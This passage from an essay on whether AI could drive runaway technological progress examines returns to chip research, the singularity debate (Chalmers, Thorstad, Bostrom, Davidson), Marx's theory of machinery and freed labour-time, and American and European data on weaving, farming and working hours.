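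Suppose that chips did the research, and that research effort rose in proportion to their density. Each doubling would still make the next one 15 per cent more work, but it would also double the effort available, so the next doubling would take only 57 per cent as long. This corresponds to a p of 1.8, which is explosive. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and the formula would give an infinite density in less than five years.

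Any return above 1 has this result if research effort rises in proportion to the technology. With a return as high as 5, effort could rise far more slowly. A doubling of density would only have to increase research by more than 15 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in technology therefore has to increase research by only a fifth of a per cent, whereas under Kremer's equation it had to increase the number of AI workers by at least half a per cent.

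The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on several conditions that have never held in the chip industry.

AI systems would have to replace human researchers completely. If some tasks still need people, and doing more of the other tasks can't make up for them, the scarcest of these "weak links" limits total output. A million times as many simulated chip designs would not help much if the same forty engineers had to approve each one. The research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured also includes the equipment and materials that R&D money buys. To supply effort in their sense, AI would have to provide the laboratories as well as the researchers, or earn enough to pay for them.

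A better chip design also adds nothing to research until the chips are manufactured in quantity, and new semiconductor plants now cost billions of dollars. Thorstad notes that the hardware also requires mines for key materials, capital equipment, and a lot of energy, which has to be generated and distributed. AI could speed up much of this, but probably not by a factor of thousands. If, for example, each new generation of chips doubled density and needed at least a year for its factories, the doubling time could fall from 24 months to 12 but no further. Growth would be faster but still exponential. It could keep accelerating only if each generation increased density by a larger factor than the last.

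The return would have to stay high, but transistors can't get much smaller. According to Thorstad, the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom. If engineers could shrink them to the width of a single atom, a flat chip would hold about a hundred times as many, which is fewer than seven doublings. Heat is a problem well before that, because packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy that must pass through it. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the rest think it has already ended. His own transistor counts are exactly on schedule up to 2022, but chips can also gain transistors by getting bigger, so this doesn't prove that density kept up. Computing power can still grow in other ways, such as stacking transistors, specialising designs or making more chips, but the return of 5 is for density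 and may not carry over to these.

Finally, the figure of 5 could be too high even for the past. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, may have contributed to progress in chips. They rightly say this doesn't weaken their finding that the productivity of chip research fell, because outside help would make that research look more productive. But it would inflate the return, which is calculated as if all of the progress came from the industry's own effort. Better computers would inflate it too, because chip designers use them and R&D accounts record only what they cost, while the computing power that a dollar buys has risen enormously.

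If every 1 per cent of extra density added 0.3 per cent to true research effort without being recorded in the accounts, true effort would have grown by about 17.5 per cent a year instead of 7, and the return would have been 2. For the return to fall to 1, the hidden contribution would have to be about 0.8 per cent, which seems a lot for an industry in which people still did most of the thinking.

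### Chalmers, Thorstad and the replies

Philosophers have mostly argued about a more general version of the same question. Chalmers (2010) based Good's argument for an intelligence explosion on what he called the proportionality thesis, that skill at designing intelligent systems always rises at least in proportion to the designer's intelligence. Under this thesis, if a system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor, its successor will be at least another 10 per cent more intelligent, and the improvements won't dwindle.

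Chalmers offered Alan Turing as evidence for the proportionality thesis. He thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his example is weak evidence that proportionality would last through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Turing's unusual ability was in designing computers, and that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design one. Both replies seem right. They leave the thesis without support, although they don't show that it is false.

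Thorstad's positive case starts from the claim that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back: the fish that remain are deeper and harder to fool. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find. He argues that even mild diminishing returns have a very large effect when they compound over many cycles of self-improvement. His main example from computing is the eighteenfold fall in research productivity for chips.

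Chips are an odd example to choose, since they have the mildest diminishing returns of any technology in the table. With a return of 5, the next doubling after 30 doublings would be 64 times as hard as the first, but the chips would be a billion times as dense. If even a small part of that improvement went into research effort, it would easily outweigh the factor of 64. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas defeats the singularity thesis only if the return is too low for the additional research effort to make up for it. The economy's return of 0.3 clearly would be too low, even if research effort rose in proportion to the technology.

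The same point applies to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model of an intelligence explosion reaches infinity after 18 months. Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had historically doubled computer capacity every 18 months. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that this is a misunderstanding, because the effort was increasing all along. But correcting the mistake lowers p only slightly if effort grows in proportion to the technology. If constant effort had produced steady doublings, p would be 2, and with the return of 5 that the actual history suggests, it is 1.8. Bostrom's larger assumption is that machines could supply the effort at all.

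Thorstad's objection from bottlenecks is stronger because it challenges that assumption. He borrows a point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, that a process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast, so a single step that can't be sped up is enough to prevent runaway growth.

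It isn't enough to prevent a large acceleration, though. Suppose AI made research on some technology ten times as fast, but never faster than that, and the technology had a return of 5 and had been doubling every two years. Progress would jump to ten times its old pace, then slow down as ideas got harder to find, returning to the old pace only once the technology was 100,000 times better. That would take about 13 years, instead of 33 at the old pace. With a return of 0.3, the gain would be almost negligible, and the extra speed would be gone before the technology had doubled.

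Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini base their reply to the critics, *Rebooting the Singularity*, partly on this kind of distinction. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, which requires the extreme growth that Thorstad disputes, from a weak version, which requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and that the objections are much less effective against it. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a model of the conditions under which strong growth would occur.

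That model makes the important assumption that doubling the computing power available to AI researchers doubles the research they do. Critics reply that giving an AI system twice as long to think does not make its answers twice as good. This is true, but twice the computing power can also run twice as many copies, which can work on different problems, as additional employees would. A better objection is that the copies would share blind spots, so ten thousand copies of one excellent researcher would probably achieve less than ten thousand excellent researchers who disagreed with each other.

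How much this matters depends on the return. With a return of 5, doubling the technology only has to bring 15 per cent more useful research, so the copies could be very repetitive. With a return of 1.5, it has to bring about 59 per cent more, and the blind spots might well decide the outcome. The return on AI software research, which needs no new factories, has to be measured separately from the return for chips.

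Thorstad's remaining objections hold against the most extreme forecasts. Physical limits make it risky to extrapolate any single technology through dozens more doublings. But the singularity thesis requires only enough room for improvement above human ability, and we can't infer how much there is from the width of an atom. Kurzweil's extrapolation fails because hardware and intelligence are weakly linked, but that doesn't settle how much research better hardware could do.

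*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI systems improving themselves could credibly cause rapid changes that matter for safety. This fits the arithmetic of bottlenecks fairly well, since a single tenfold speed-up could have large consequences without leading to runaway growth. The singularity thesis claims a good deal more than this, because AI could improve dangerously fast for several years and still stop short of superintelligence.

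## Marx on machinery: how automation shrinks necessary labour-time

Chips improved steadily because firms kept adding researchers. According to step 3 of the trend argument, machines can free people for such work. Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist, developed the theory that links machines to labour-time most directly. He wanted to explain why factory owners kept buying machinery and why their workers' days got no shorter, but we can also use his theory to calculate how much time an improvement frees and check whether that time could keep progress accelerating.

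### Necessary and surplus labour

Marx divides the working day into necessary labour-time, which pays for the workers' living, and surplus labour-time, in which they work for their employer's benefit. He thought all profit came from surplus labour-time. His example in *Capital Volume One* (1867) is a 12-hour day with 10 necessary hours and 2 surplus hours. Each hour of work adds sixpence of value, so a worker adds six shillings a day and gets five in wages, and the employer keeps the remaining one.

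An employer can increase the surplus by making the working day longer, but the surplus also grows if the necessary part of the day shrinks. In a 12-hour day, if the goods that workers live on take 9 hours to make instead of 10, the surplus rises from 2 hours to 3, even though the workers consume as much as before. Only better ways of making the goods that workers buy, or the tools and materials that go into them, have this effect, so a better way of making jewellery does not reduce necessary labour-time.

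The labour-time per unit of one product can therefore fall enormously while necessary labour-time hardly changes. Using a Blackburn lecturer's figures, Marx calculated that spinning 366 pounds of cotton took 27,000 hours with spinning wheels and 150 hours with machines, a 180-fold reduction. But yarn was only one of many necessities. If workers had spent half an hour a day earning the price of their yarn before the machines (an invented figure), necessary labour-time would have fallen by slightly less than half an hour a day.

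### Why competition makes firms mechanise

Marx uses competition to explain why individual employers raise productivity, even though they don't set out to shrink necessary labour-time in general. Suppose a worker makes 12 articles a day, and each sells for a shilling and contains sixpence worth of materials. One firm finds a way to make 24 a day and lowers the price to tenpence to sell twice as many. The day's output now brings in 20 shillings, of which 12 pay for materials and 5 for wages, so the firm makes three shillings a day from each worker instead of one.

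Its competitors must adopt the new method or lose their customers. Once they all have it, the price falls to ninepence and the firm is back to one shilling per worker, so it needs another improvement to get ahead again. If workers buy the article, wages can now fall too, and necessary labour-time shrinks for everyone.

This is a good reason to expect step 2 to continue for as long as firms compete, even if Marx was wrong about where profit comes from. It doesn't imply that working hours will fall. Marx notes that a worker who becomes ten times as productive can still work 12 hours and make 1,200 articles instead of 120, or work 14 hours and make 1,400.

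### The passage on machines

Ten years earlier, Marx had drawn a more dramatic conclusion. His notebooks of 1857–58, first published in Moscow in 1939–41 as the *Grundrisse*, include a passage now known as *The Fragment on Machines*. It describes a factory whose machinery forms a single automatic system. The workers stand beside the process as "watchman and regulator" instead of making the product by their own skill and strength. The factory's output depends less on their hours than on the state of science and how well people apply it to production.

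Marx thought automation would eventually destroy capitalism by shrinking necessary labour-time. Capitalists try to minimise the labour-time in each product, yet they still measure wealth by labour-time and depend on it for their profits. He called capital "the moving contradiction" for this reason. He expected production for exchange to break down once labour was no longer the main source of wealth. Workers would take control of their own surplus labour, society would reduce necessary labour to a minimum, and everyone would have time for art and science.

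Parts of the passage closely resemble the trend argument. Marx writes that as everyday goods become easier to make, society can put more of its labour into machines, railways and other means of production. At a certain stage, invention "becomes a business", though he adds that most machines arose differently, through a division of labour that split crafts into simpler and simpler movements until a mechanism could perform them. He also says that free time makes people more capable, which in turn raises the productivity of their labour.

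That amounts to a feedback loop. Better machines free time, people use it to develop their abilities, and more capable people improve production further. But people still do all the improving, so the amount of time machines can free limits how powerful the loop can be.

### How much time there is to free

Suppose 4 hours of an 8-hour day are necessary, and productivity keeps doubling while workers consume the same amount. In the table, the surplus product is what workers make in their surplus hours, and one unit is what an hour of work produced at the start.

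| Doublings of productivity | Necessary labour | Freed by the last doubling | Surplus labour | Surplus product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | | 4 hours | 4 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 7 hours | 28 |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 7.5 hours | 60 |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.75 hours | 124 |
| 10 | 14 seconds | 14 seconds | almost 8 hours | 8,188 |

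The freed time adds up to

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ hours.}$$

Progress can free at most 4 hours, because only 4 hours of labour were necessary to begin with. If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year, the first 23 years free 2 hours and the next 23 free 1 hour. After a century, only about 12 minutes of necessary labour remain for later progress to free.

Marx did this calculation himself in an earlier part of the *Grundrisse*. He started with half a day of necessary labour. The first doubling of productivity frees a quarter of a day, and the next frees an eighth. Once necessary labour is down to a sixteenth of the day, another doubling frees only a thirty-second. He then imagined that necessary labour had fallen to a thousandth of the day and that productivity rose a thousandfold. This would free 999 millionths of a day, or about 29 seconds out of 8 hours.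 (Marx mistakenly converted the fraction to roughly an eleventh of a day, or almost three-quarters of an hour, but this doesn't affect his argument.) He concluded that the more surplus labour capital already has, "the more terribly must it develop the productive force" to gain a little more.

*Capital* is less careful than the notebooks about how relative surplus-value (the surplus gained by shrinking necessary labour) grows, calling it "directly proportional" to productivity. In Marx's own example there, the cost of a worker's necessities falls from five shillings to three, so labour has become 1.67 times as productive, and the surplus triples from one shilling to three. A second equal improvement would raise the surplus only to 4.2 shillings.

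To apply this to step 5, suppose that one worker in a hundred does research at the start and that all the freed time goes into more research. The first doubling of productivity makes research effort 26 times as large. The second increases it by only 48 per cent, the third by 16 per cent and the fourth by 7 per cent.

But each doubling also takes more work than the last. With the return of 5 found for chips, it takes about 15 per cent more, and progress would speed up until the fourth doubling and slow down from the fifth. With a return of 0.3, the figure for the United States economy, each doubling takes ten times as much work as the last, and the third would last nearly seven times as long as the second. Freed labour-time can therefore speed up progress for a while, but it can't drive a runaway process by itself.

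This calculation favours the trend argument because it assumes that workers never consume more. If their standard of living rises as fast as productivity, necessary labour stays at 4 hours and the machines free no time. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out other sources of extra labour. Marx describes how machines that needed little muscular strength allowed employers to hire women and children, so that four members of a family might work where one had worked before. But these sources also run out, because the hours in a day and the number of people in a family are limited.

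The last column of the table has no such limit and keeps roughly doubling. Society could use this surplus product to build laboratories and feed researchers. But if people have to do the thinking, the hours available for it are limited, and cheaper bread and cloth don't make each hour more productive. The growing surplus could supply ever more research only if it could be used to build machines that do the research. Step 3 can therefore contribute to a runaway process only with step 4.

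### When a machine is worth buying

Marx's theory also suggests that automation can stall even when the technology exists. A machine saves society labour if making it takes less labour than it replaces. But an employer gains only if the machine costs less than the wages it replaces, which is a stricter test because, in Marx's theory, wages cover only part of the value that workers add.

Marx imagines a machine that costs £3,000, the same as a year's wages for the 150 men it displaces. If half of their day is surplus labour, the men add £6,000 of value in a year. If the machine lasted a year and cost £4,000 instead, it would take a third less labour to make than it saves, on Marx's assumption that prices reflect labour-time. But it would cost £1,000 more than the men's wages, so no employer would buy it.

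Cheap labour therefore delays automation. Marx reports that Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English didn't use it because their stone-breakers earned so little. English boat owners sometimes used women instead of horses to haul canal boats. Mine owners turned to machinery only after the law forbade them to employ women and children under ten. English engineers invented machines that only North American firms used.

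Automation can slow itself down by lowering wages. Marx argued that machines in some industries displaced so many workers that wages fell in others, making machines unprofitable there. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Displaced workers become a cheap and insecure labour force, which gives firms less reason to buy expensive robots. This argument doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value, because employers need only compare the cost of machines with the cost of labour.

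Marx's condition is a real problem for step 2, but probably a much smaller one for step 4. AI researchers cost far more than stone-breakers, so a machine that replaced them could be very expensive and still save money. The condition therefore suggests that AI companies could well automate their research while people still clean the offices, because the cleaners are cheaper than the robots. The trend argument can give a different impression, that research must come last, after machines have taken over everything simpler.

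### Did Marx correct himself?

Marx never published the passage on machines, and many scholars think he came to disagree with it. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, reads it as a chain of four inferences and finds a fault in each. The inferences are that direct labour gradually disappears from production, that it therefore stops being the main source of wealth, that labour-time then stops being the measure of wealth, and that capitalism therefore collapses.

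The first leaves out the condition for adopting machines, since firms have no reason to replace workers who cost less than the machine. In the second, "wealth" is ambiguous. If it means useful goods, labour was never the only great source, because soil and tools contribute too. If it means value, the labour that went into the machines counts as well as the labour of the people who tend them. The third rests on a confusion between the hours a particular worker puts in and the average labour needed across society to make a product, which determines value in Marx's mature theory. Even if labour-time did become a poor measure, it's hard to see why that would make capitalism collapse.

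Heinrich attributes the mistake partly to when Marx was writing. Marx began the notebooks during the world economic crisis of 1857, which he expected to end in revolution. The crisis soon passed, and capitalism came out of it stronger. In *Capital*, Marx reduces the great contradiction to a puzzle that the French economist François Quesnay had used to tease his opponents: why do capitalists, who care only about exchange-value, keep lowering the exchange-value of their products? Marx answers that they care about the surplus in the product, and cheaper production increases it. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, also finds the passage inconsistent with *Capital*, because the passage treats value as arising only in physical production.

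Heinrich's case is convincing on the collapse of capitalism. His first objection also applies to the trend argument, because Marx saw machines spreading and assumed they would replace nearly all direct labour. But Marx also observed that machines become cheaper when other machines make them, so a job that costs too much to automate today may be worth automating later. Heinrich's case doesn't affect the arithmetic of freed time, since *Capital* divides the working day in the same way.

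### Capitalism without humans

In the orthodox Marxist view, machines transfer value to what they produce but create none. If a machine makes 10,000 articles before it wears out, each article takes on a ten-thousandth of the machine's value, which comes from the labour that built it. On this view, even a very capable AI system is still a machine, so an economy run entirely by AI would produce goods but no new value and no profit.

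Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, ask whether this would still be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. According to Khreiche's *Book Review*, they take AGI and superintelligence seriously and consider them in the context of a human species that has become surplus. The idea goes back to Kjøsen's thought experiment about capitalism without humans. If machines could do everything workers do, they might also take workers' place in Marx's theory, creating surplus value so that capitalism could continue.

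An orthodox Marxist could answer that workers sell their labour for wages, whereas a company owns its AI systems, as it might own a horse. No experiment could settle this, because the two sides can agree on everything the machines do and still disagree about whether to call the result value. The dispute hardly matters for the singularity thesis, because machines that designed better machines would be just as powerful even if their work created no value in Marx's sense.

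The thought experiment is more useful for calculating what freed labour-time could produce. Unlike human workers, AI systems could use their surplus labour to produce more of their own kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system runs 24 hours a day, works 6 hours to pay for its electricity and repairs, and spends the other 18 building more systems like itself. If each new system takes 2,400 hours of work to build, the number of systems grows by 0.75 per cent a day and doubles in about three months.

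If productivity doubles, upkeep takes 3 hours. As in the human case, this saving is smaller than the previous one of 6 hours, and later savings would be smaller still. But a new system now takes 50 days of work instead of 100, so the number of systems grows by 1.75 per cent a day and doubles in 40 days. After another doubling of productivity, it doubles in 19 days. Growth keeps accelerating because the fixed length of the day no longer limits the total number of working hours. More output leads to more workers, a link that the demographic transition broke for humans. Restoring it would take machines that do the physical work as well as the research.

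### Would there still be profits?

Marx's prediction that automation will undermine profit is a different matter, because it depends on the labour theory of value, the claim that the value of a product comes from the labour-time society needs to make it. Most economists today reject this theory. The economist Branko Milanovic nevertheless took it as a starting point in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026), to see what it implied for AI. (As far as he knew, nobody had asked the question before, although *Inhuman Power* had appeared seven years earlier.)

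If labour is the only source of surplus value, Milanovic argues, a fully automated economy has no profits, and capitalists won't invest without them. The automated sector can still be profitable if another sector employs many people, for instance in nursing, teaching, sport or fine cooking. Competition evens out profit rates between the sectors, so part of the surplus value produced by these workers goes to the owners of the automated sector.

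Suppose the automated sector has 900 units of capital and no workers, while the labour-intensive sector has 50 in equipment, pays 50 in wages and produces a surplus of 50. Total profit is 50 on a capital of 1,000, or 5 per cent. At that rate, the automated sector gets 45 of the 50. The profit rate rises to about 9 per cent if the labour-intensive sector doubles in size, and falls to zero if that sector disappears.

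Milanovic reaches a similar result without the labour theory of value. In a fully automated economy nobody earns wages, so it's unclear who would buy the products. Unless governments redistribute income on a huge scale, demand collapses, and so do profits. He concludes that labour-intensive work will have to grow alongside AI. His argument shows at most that such an economy needs that work to stay profitable, not that people will still be better than machines at anything or that enough customers will prefer a human nurse or figure skater.

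The argument from demand also has a gap. A commenter on the essay objected, citing the economist Kalecki, that profits can come from capitalists' own spending on investment and consumption. In principle, AI companies could keep selling to one another, with chip makers buying robots and robot makers buying chips, while hardly anyone else had any income. That would be terrible for most people, but the lack of wages would not necessarily stop the companies' owners from investing in better AI.

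## Weaving, farming and the working week: where the saved labour went

Marx calculated how much labour-time machines could free if consumption stayed the same. In practice, people consumed far more, worked somewhat shorter hours and moved into other jobs. To test step 3 of the trend argument, we need to know what share of the saved labour went into research. American records of weaving, farming and working hours are good enough for a rough answer.

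### More weavers, with 98 per cent less labour

In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew, according to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The figure comes from the American economist James Bessen, who used patents, weaving manuals and working looms in museums to reconstruct the change in *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008).

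On a handloom, the weaver raised and lowered the long threads, sent the shuttle across, pressed the new thread into place and wound up the finished cloth. The first power looms did all of this, so a skilled weaver could tend two looms instead of one. By 1902, a weaver was tending seven or eight and making over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver in 1802. (That is a saving of about 96 per cent, whereas 98 per cent would mean 50 times as much cloth. The argument works with either figure.)

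The weaver still had to mend broken threads, spot faults and, until the end of the century, change the bobbin whenever the yarn ran out. If a loom runs for five minutes on one bobbin and the weaver takes half a minute to change it, she can keep 11 looms going. If she learns to change it in a quarter of a minute, she can keep 21 going, and each yard takes about half as much of her time. Bessen attributes much of the shift towards saving labour to the weavers' growing knowledge and skill rather than to the inventions. But at any given speed, running twice as many looms still takes twice as many weavers.

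The total hours of work in an industry are its output multiplied by its labour-time per unit. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles as a whole rose nearly 30-fold during the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. If Americans had made all of their own cloth throughout, total hours would have grown by a factor of

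$$100 \times \frac{1}{30} \approx 3.3$$

A 25-fold rise in weaving output per hour would mean that hours quadrupled, and a 50-fold rise would mean that they doubled. Hours fall only if output grows by a smaller factor than output per hour.

People bought so much more cloth because it became so much cheaper. If competition makes the price fall in proportion to labour-time, then employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Above 1, labour-saving machines create jobs in the industry that uses them, and below 1 they destroy jobs. The table uses Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, to work out how total hours would respond to a 10 per cent rise in output per hour:

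| Industry | Early elasticity | Change in hours | Late elasticity | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +11% | 0.02 (1995) | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +27% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +73% | 0.15 (2007) | −8% |

(The elasticities are for demand per person, so population growth doesn't inflate them.)

Bessen argues that the decline happened because people value some uses of a product much more than others. When cloth was expensive, they bought it mainly for the most valuable uses, such as a first set of clothes. As the price fell, they bought it for other uses too, including curtains, until they had about as much as they wanted. The machines kept improving after that, so mills needed fewer workers. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, although imports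 caused some of the later losses.

More jobs did not necessarily mean better ones. In Britain, cheap machine-spun yarn raised the number of handloom weavers from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, before power looms ruined their trade. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the country's largest industries.

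The labour saving in weaving was not unusual. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020), in *‘Mechanization Takes Command’*, found that production tasks in late nineteenth-century American manufacturing took 85 per cent less time by machine than by hand. With that saving, output had to grow nearly sevenfold to keep total hours of work the same.

### Why farming lost its workers

Output per hour grew more slowly in farming than in weaving, but farming still lost most of its workers. Bessen cites estimates that output per hour grew by 2.6 per cent a year in wheat and 2.4 per cent in corn between about 1850 and 1905, compared with 3 per cent in cotton textiles. At those rates, a crop that took 100 hours of labour around 1850 took about 24 hours around 1905 if it was wheat and about 27 if it was corn.

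The difference was in demand. Someone who can afford ten times as much cloth may well find uses for it, but nobody eats ten times as much bread. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food. This is known as Engel's law, after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel.

According to Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015), about 45 per cent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1870. The share fell to about 41 per cent in 1900, 2 per cent in 2000 and barely 1 per cent by 2015. For the share to fall from 45 to 1 per cent, food output per farm worker had to grow about 45 times as much as food output per American worker overall.

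Most of these workers' children and grandchildren did not settle permanently in weaving or steel either. By 2015, more than a third of American workers were professionals or managers, and more than two-fifths had clerical, sales or non-domestic service jobs. Each group had made up less than 5 per cent of the workforce in 1870.

Nineteenth-century weaving automated faster than farming but still added workers. We therefore can't tell from how fast an industry automates whether it will release labour for other uses.

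### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

People can also take the saved labour as free time, and the British economist John Maynard Keynes expected them to take a great deal of it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He suggested "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", mainly because people would still want some work to feel content.

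He was right about output. Friedman calculates that in 2015 American output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The full-time working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then it stopped falling and was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

If output per person is eight times as high as in 1929 and the working week has fallen from 47 hours to 38.5, output per hour is almost ten times as high (assuming the same share of people work). Producing the 1929 level of output per person would now take only 4.8 hours a week. Better technology has therefore saved about 42 hours a week. Americans took 8.5 of those hours as a shorter week and used the other 34 or so to produce more. They could have worked Keynes's 15-hour week and still been about three times as rich as in 1929.

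Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He thought absolute needs would soon be satisfied. This was a good prediction for individual products, as the elasticities for cloth and steel show. But people who had enough cloth bought cars, and later products that Keynes had never heard of.

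Friedman considers several reasons why the week stopped shrinking and gives most weight to inequality. Median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012. Most families did not become nearly eight times as rich, so they had less reason to cut their hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* gives a similar explanation, that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Friedman also considers that work has become more pleasant since people left farms and dangerous factories, and that many Americans now find their friends and sense of identity at work, but these changes were too gradual to explain a sudden halt in the 1970s.

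The timing fits well for the United States, but other countries make the explanation look incomplete. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, assembled annual hours per worker for 14 countries:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,008 | 1,853 | 1,840 | 1,878 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,023 | 1,815 | 1,806 | 1,797 |
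| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,112 | 1,758 | 1,698 | 1,653 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,372 | 1,696 | 1,541 | 1,463 |
| Average of all 14 | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,132 | 1,759 | 1,682 | 1,627 |

Inequality widened in almost all rich countries, as Friedman himself notes, yet German hours fell by another 14 per cent between 1980 and 2000. Huberman and Minns found that the gap in hours between Europe and the countries Europeans had settled was much older than the 1970s. Even before 1913, hours fell further in Europe, where wages grew faster and were less unequal, and where a growing number of working men gained the vote. Holidays also made a large difference, with days off rising between 1870 and 2000 from 4 to 20 a year in the United States and from 13 to 42.5 in Germany. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, disputes Huberman and Minns's method and uses New Zealand's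 history to challenge their conclusions.

Even the shortest working year in the series, 1,352 hours in the Netherlands in 2000, was nearly twice as long as a year of 15-hour weeks.

Until 1938 the figures cover full-time production workers outside farming, but from 1950 they cover all workers, including part-timers. For Denmark the two methods differ by 17 hours in 1950 and by 161 hours in 2000, so part of the later fall in hours comes from the spread of part-time work. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) joins the early figures to another database that runs to 2019, and describes them as a good approximation despite the change in definition.

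### Could intelligent machines lengthen the working week?

Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, argues, contrary to Keynes, that better machines will make people work longer until machines can replace people entirely and reproduce as cheaply as people do. Workers who compete with machines for wages can offer little except more of their time, they can no longer go back to subsistence farming, and they have no strong labour movement to protect them. He thinks the main danger is that extremely long hours will become normal, not that people will run out of work.

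His best evidence is the first industrial revolution. He puts the working year at roughly 2,000 hours before it (about 180 days of 11 hours) and about 3,450 hours in the factories (69 hours a week, almost all year round). The earlier figure is shaky because he cites a study of English mining between 1400 and 1600, and the miners could easily have had other work. But the factory figure agrees with the long hours at the start of Huberman and Minns's series, so machines clearly do not automatically shorten the working day.

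Samothrakis also claims that hours have been rising again since 1980, especially outside Europe, and cites the same series, but it hardly supports him. Of the 14 countries, 11 had shorter hours in 2000 than in 1980, Canada was unchanged, and only the United States and Sweden had longer ones. Americans worked 25 more hours a year, or about half an hour more a week. Swedes worked 122 more hours a year, but still fewer in total than Americans. Friedman's figures show no lasting rise in the American working week up to 2012.

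The series fits his explanation better than his forecast. The largest fall between consecutive dates, from 2,750 hours in 1913 to 2,230 in 1929, came when unions and governments were pushing for an eight-hour day. If workers lose that kind of power, hours could rise regardless of how much work is automated.

Longer hours would add little support to the trend argument, though. If Americans went from the working year of 2000 back to that of 1870, they would supply about 65 per cent more labour, but they could do this only once. The length of the day sets a limit, as it does for Marx's necessary labour-time.

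### New tasks and the lump of labour

Farming's share of American workers fell by 44 percentage points without leaving anything like 44 per cent of the workforce unemployed. People spent their rising incomes on other things, which created work for the people who made them. This is good evidence against the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so that every hour a machine saves becomes an hour of unemployment or leisure.

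Keynes called it "technological unemployment" when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he thought it was temporary. In a 2016 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation takes over old tasks, which makes labour less scarce and gives firms a reason to invent new tasks that use it. If firms invent new tasks fast enough, labour's share of income recovers, but nothing in the model guarantees this.

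New tasks have been very common. The economist David Autor and his co-authors estimate that most Americans now work in job specialities that appeared after 1940, though some of these are probably old tasks under new names. Old jobs have also tended to survive automation, because machines usually take over only part of them. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, describes a warehouse near Boston where each robot does the work of one and a half people by fetching shelves, but an employee still picks the items off them. Bessen also compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation, whereas telegraph operators, for example, disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams.

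Computers have followed much the same pattern. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, found that between 1984 and 2007 greater computer use was associated with job losses in American manufacturing industries and slight job growth in other industries.

All of this depends on machines leaving something for people to do. When machines do 98 per cent of the work in a yard of cloth, a large enough increase in sales can keep all the weavers busy with the other 2 per cent. If machines do 99 per cent, sales have to double to employ the same number. If they do 100 per cent, there are no weavers, however much cloth people buy. Bessen accepts this. He limited his optimism to the ten or twenty years after he wrote, partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations.

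New tasks would not make up for the work people lose if machines could do those tasks as well. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that machines take over 3 per cent of people's tasks each year and that firms invent enough new tasks to replace them. If only people can do the new tasks, the number of tasks for people stays the same. If machines can do half of the new tasks from the start, the number falls by 1.5 per cent a year and halves in about 46 years. If machines can do all of the new tasks, it halves in about 23 years. The economist Daniel Susskind has modelled the extreme case, in which automation gradually spreads to every kind of task and workers end up impoverished.

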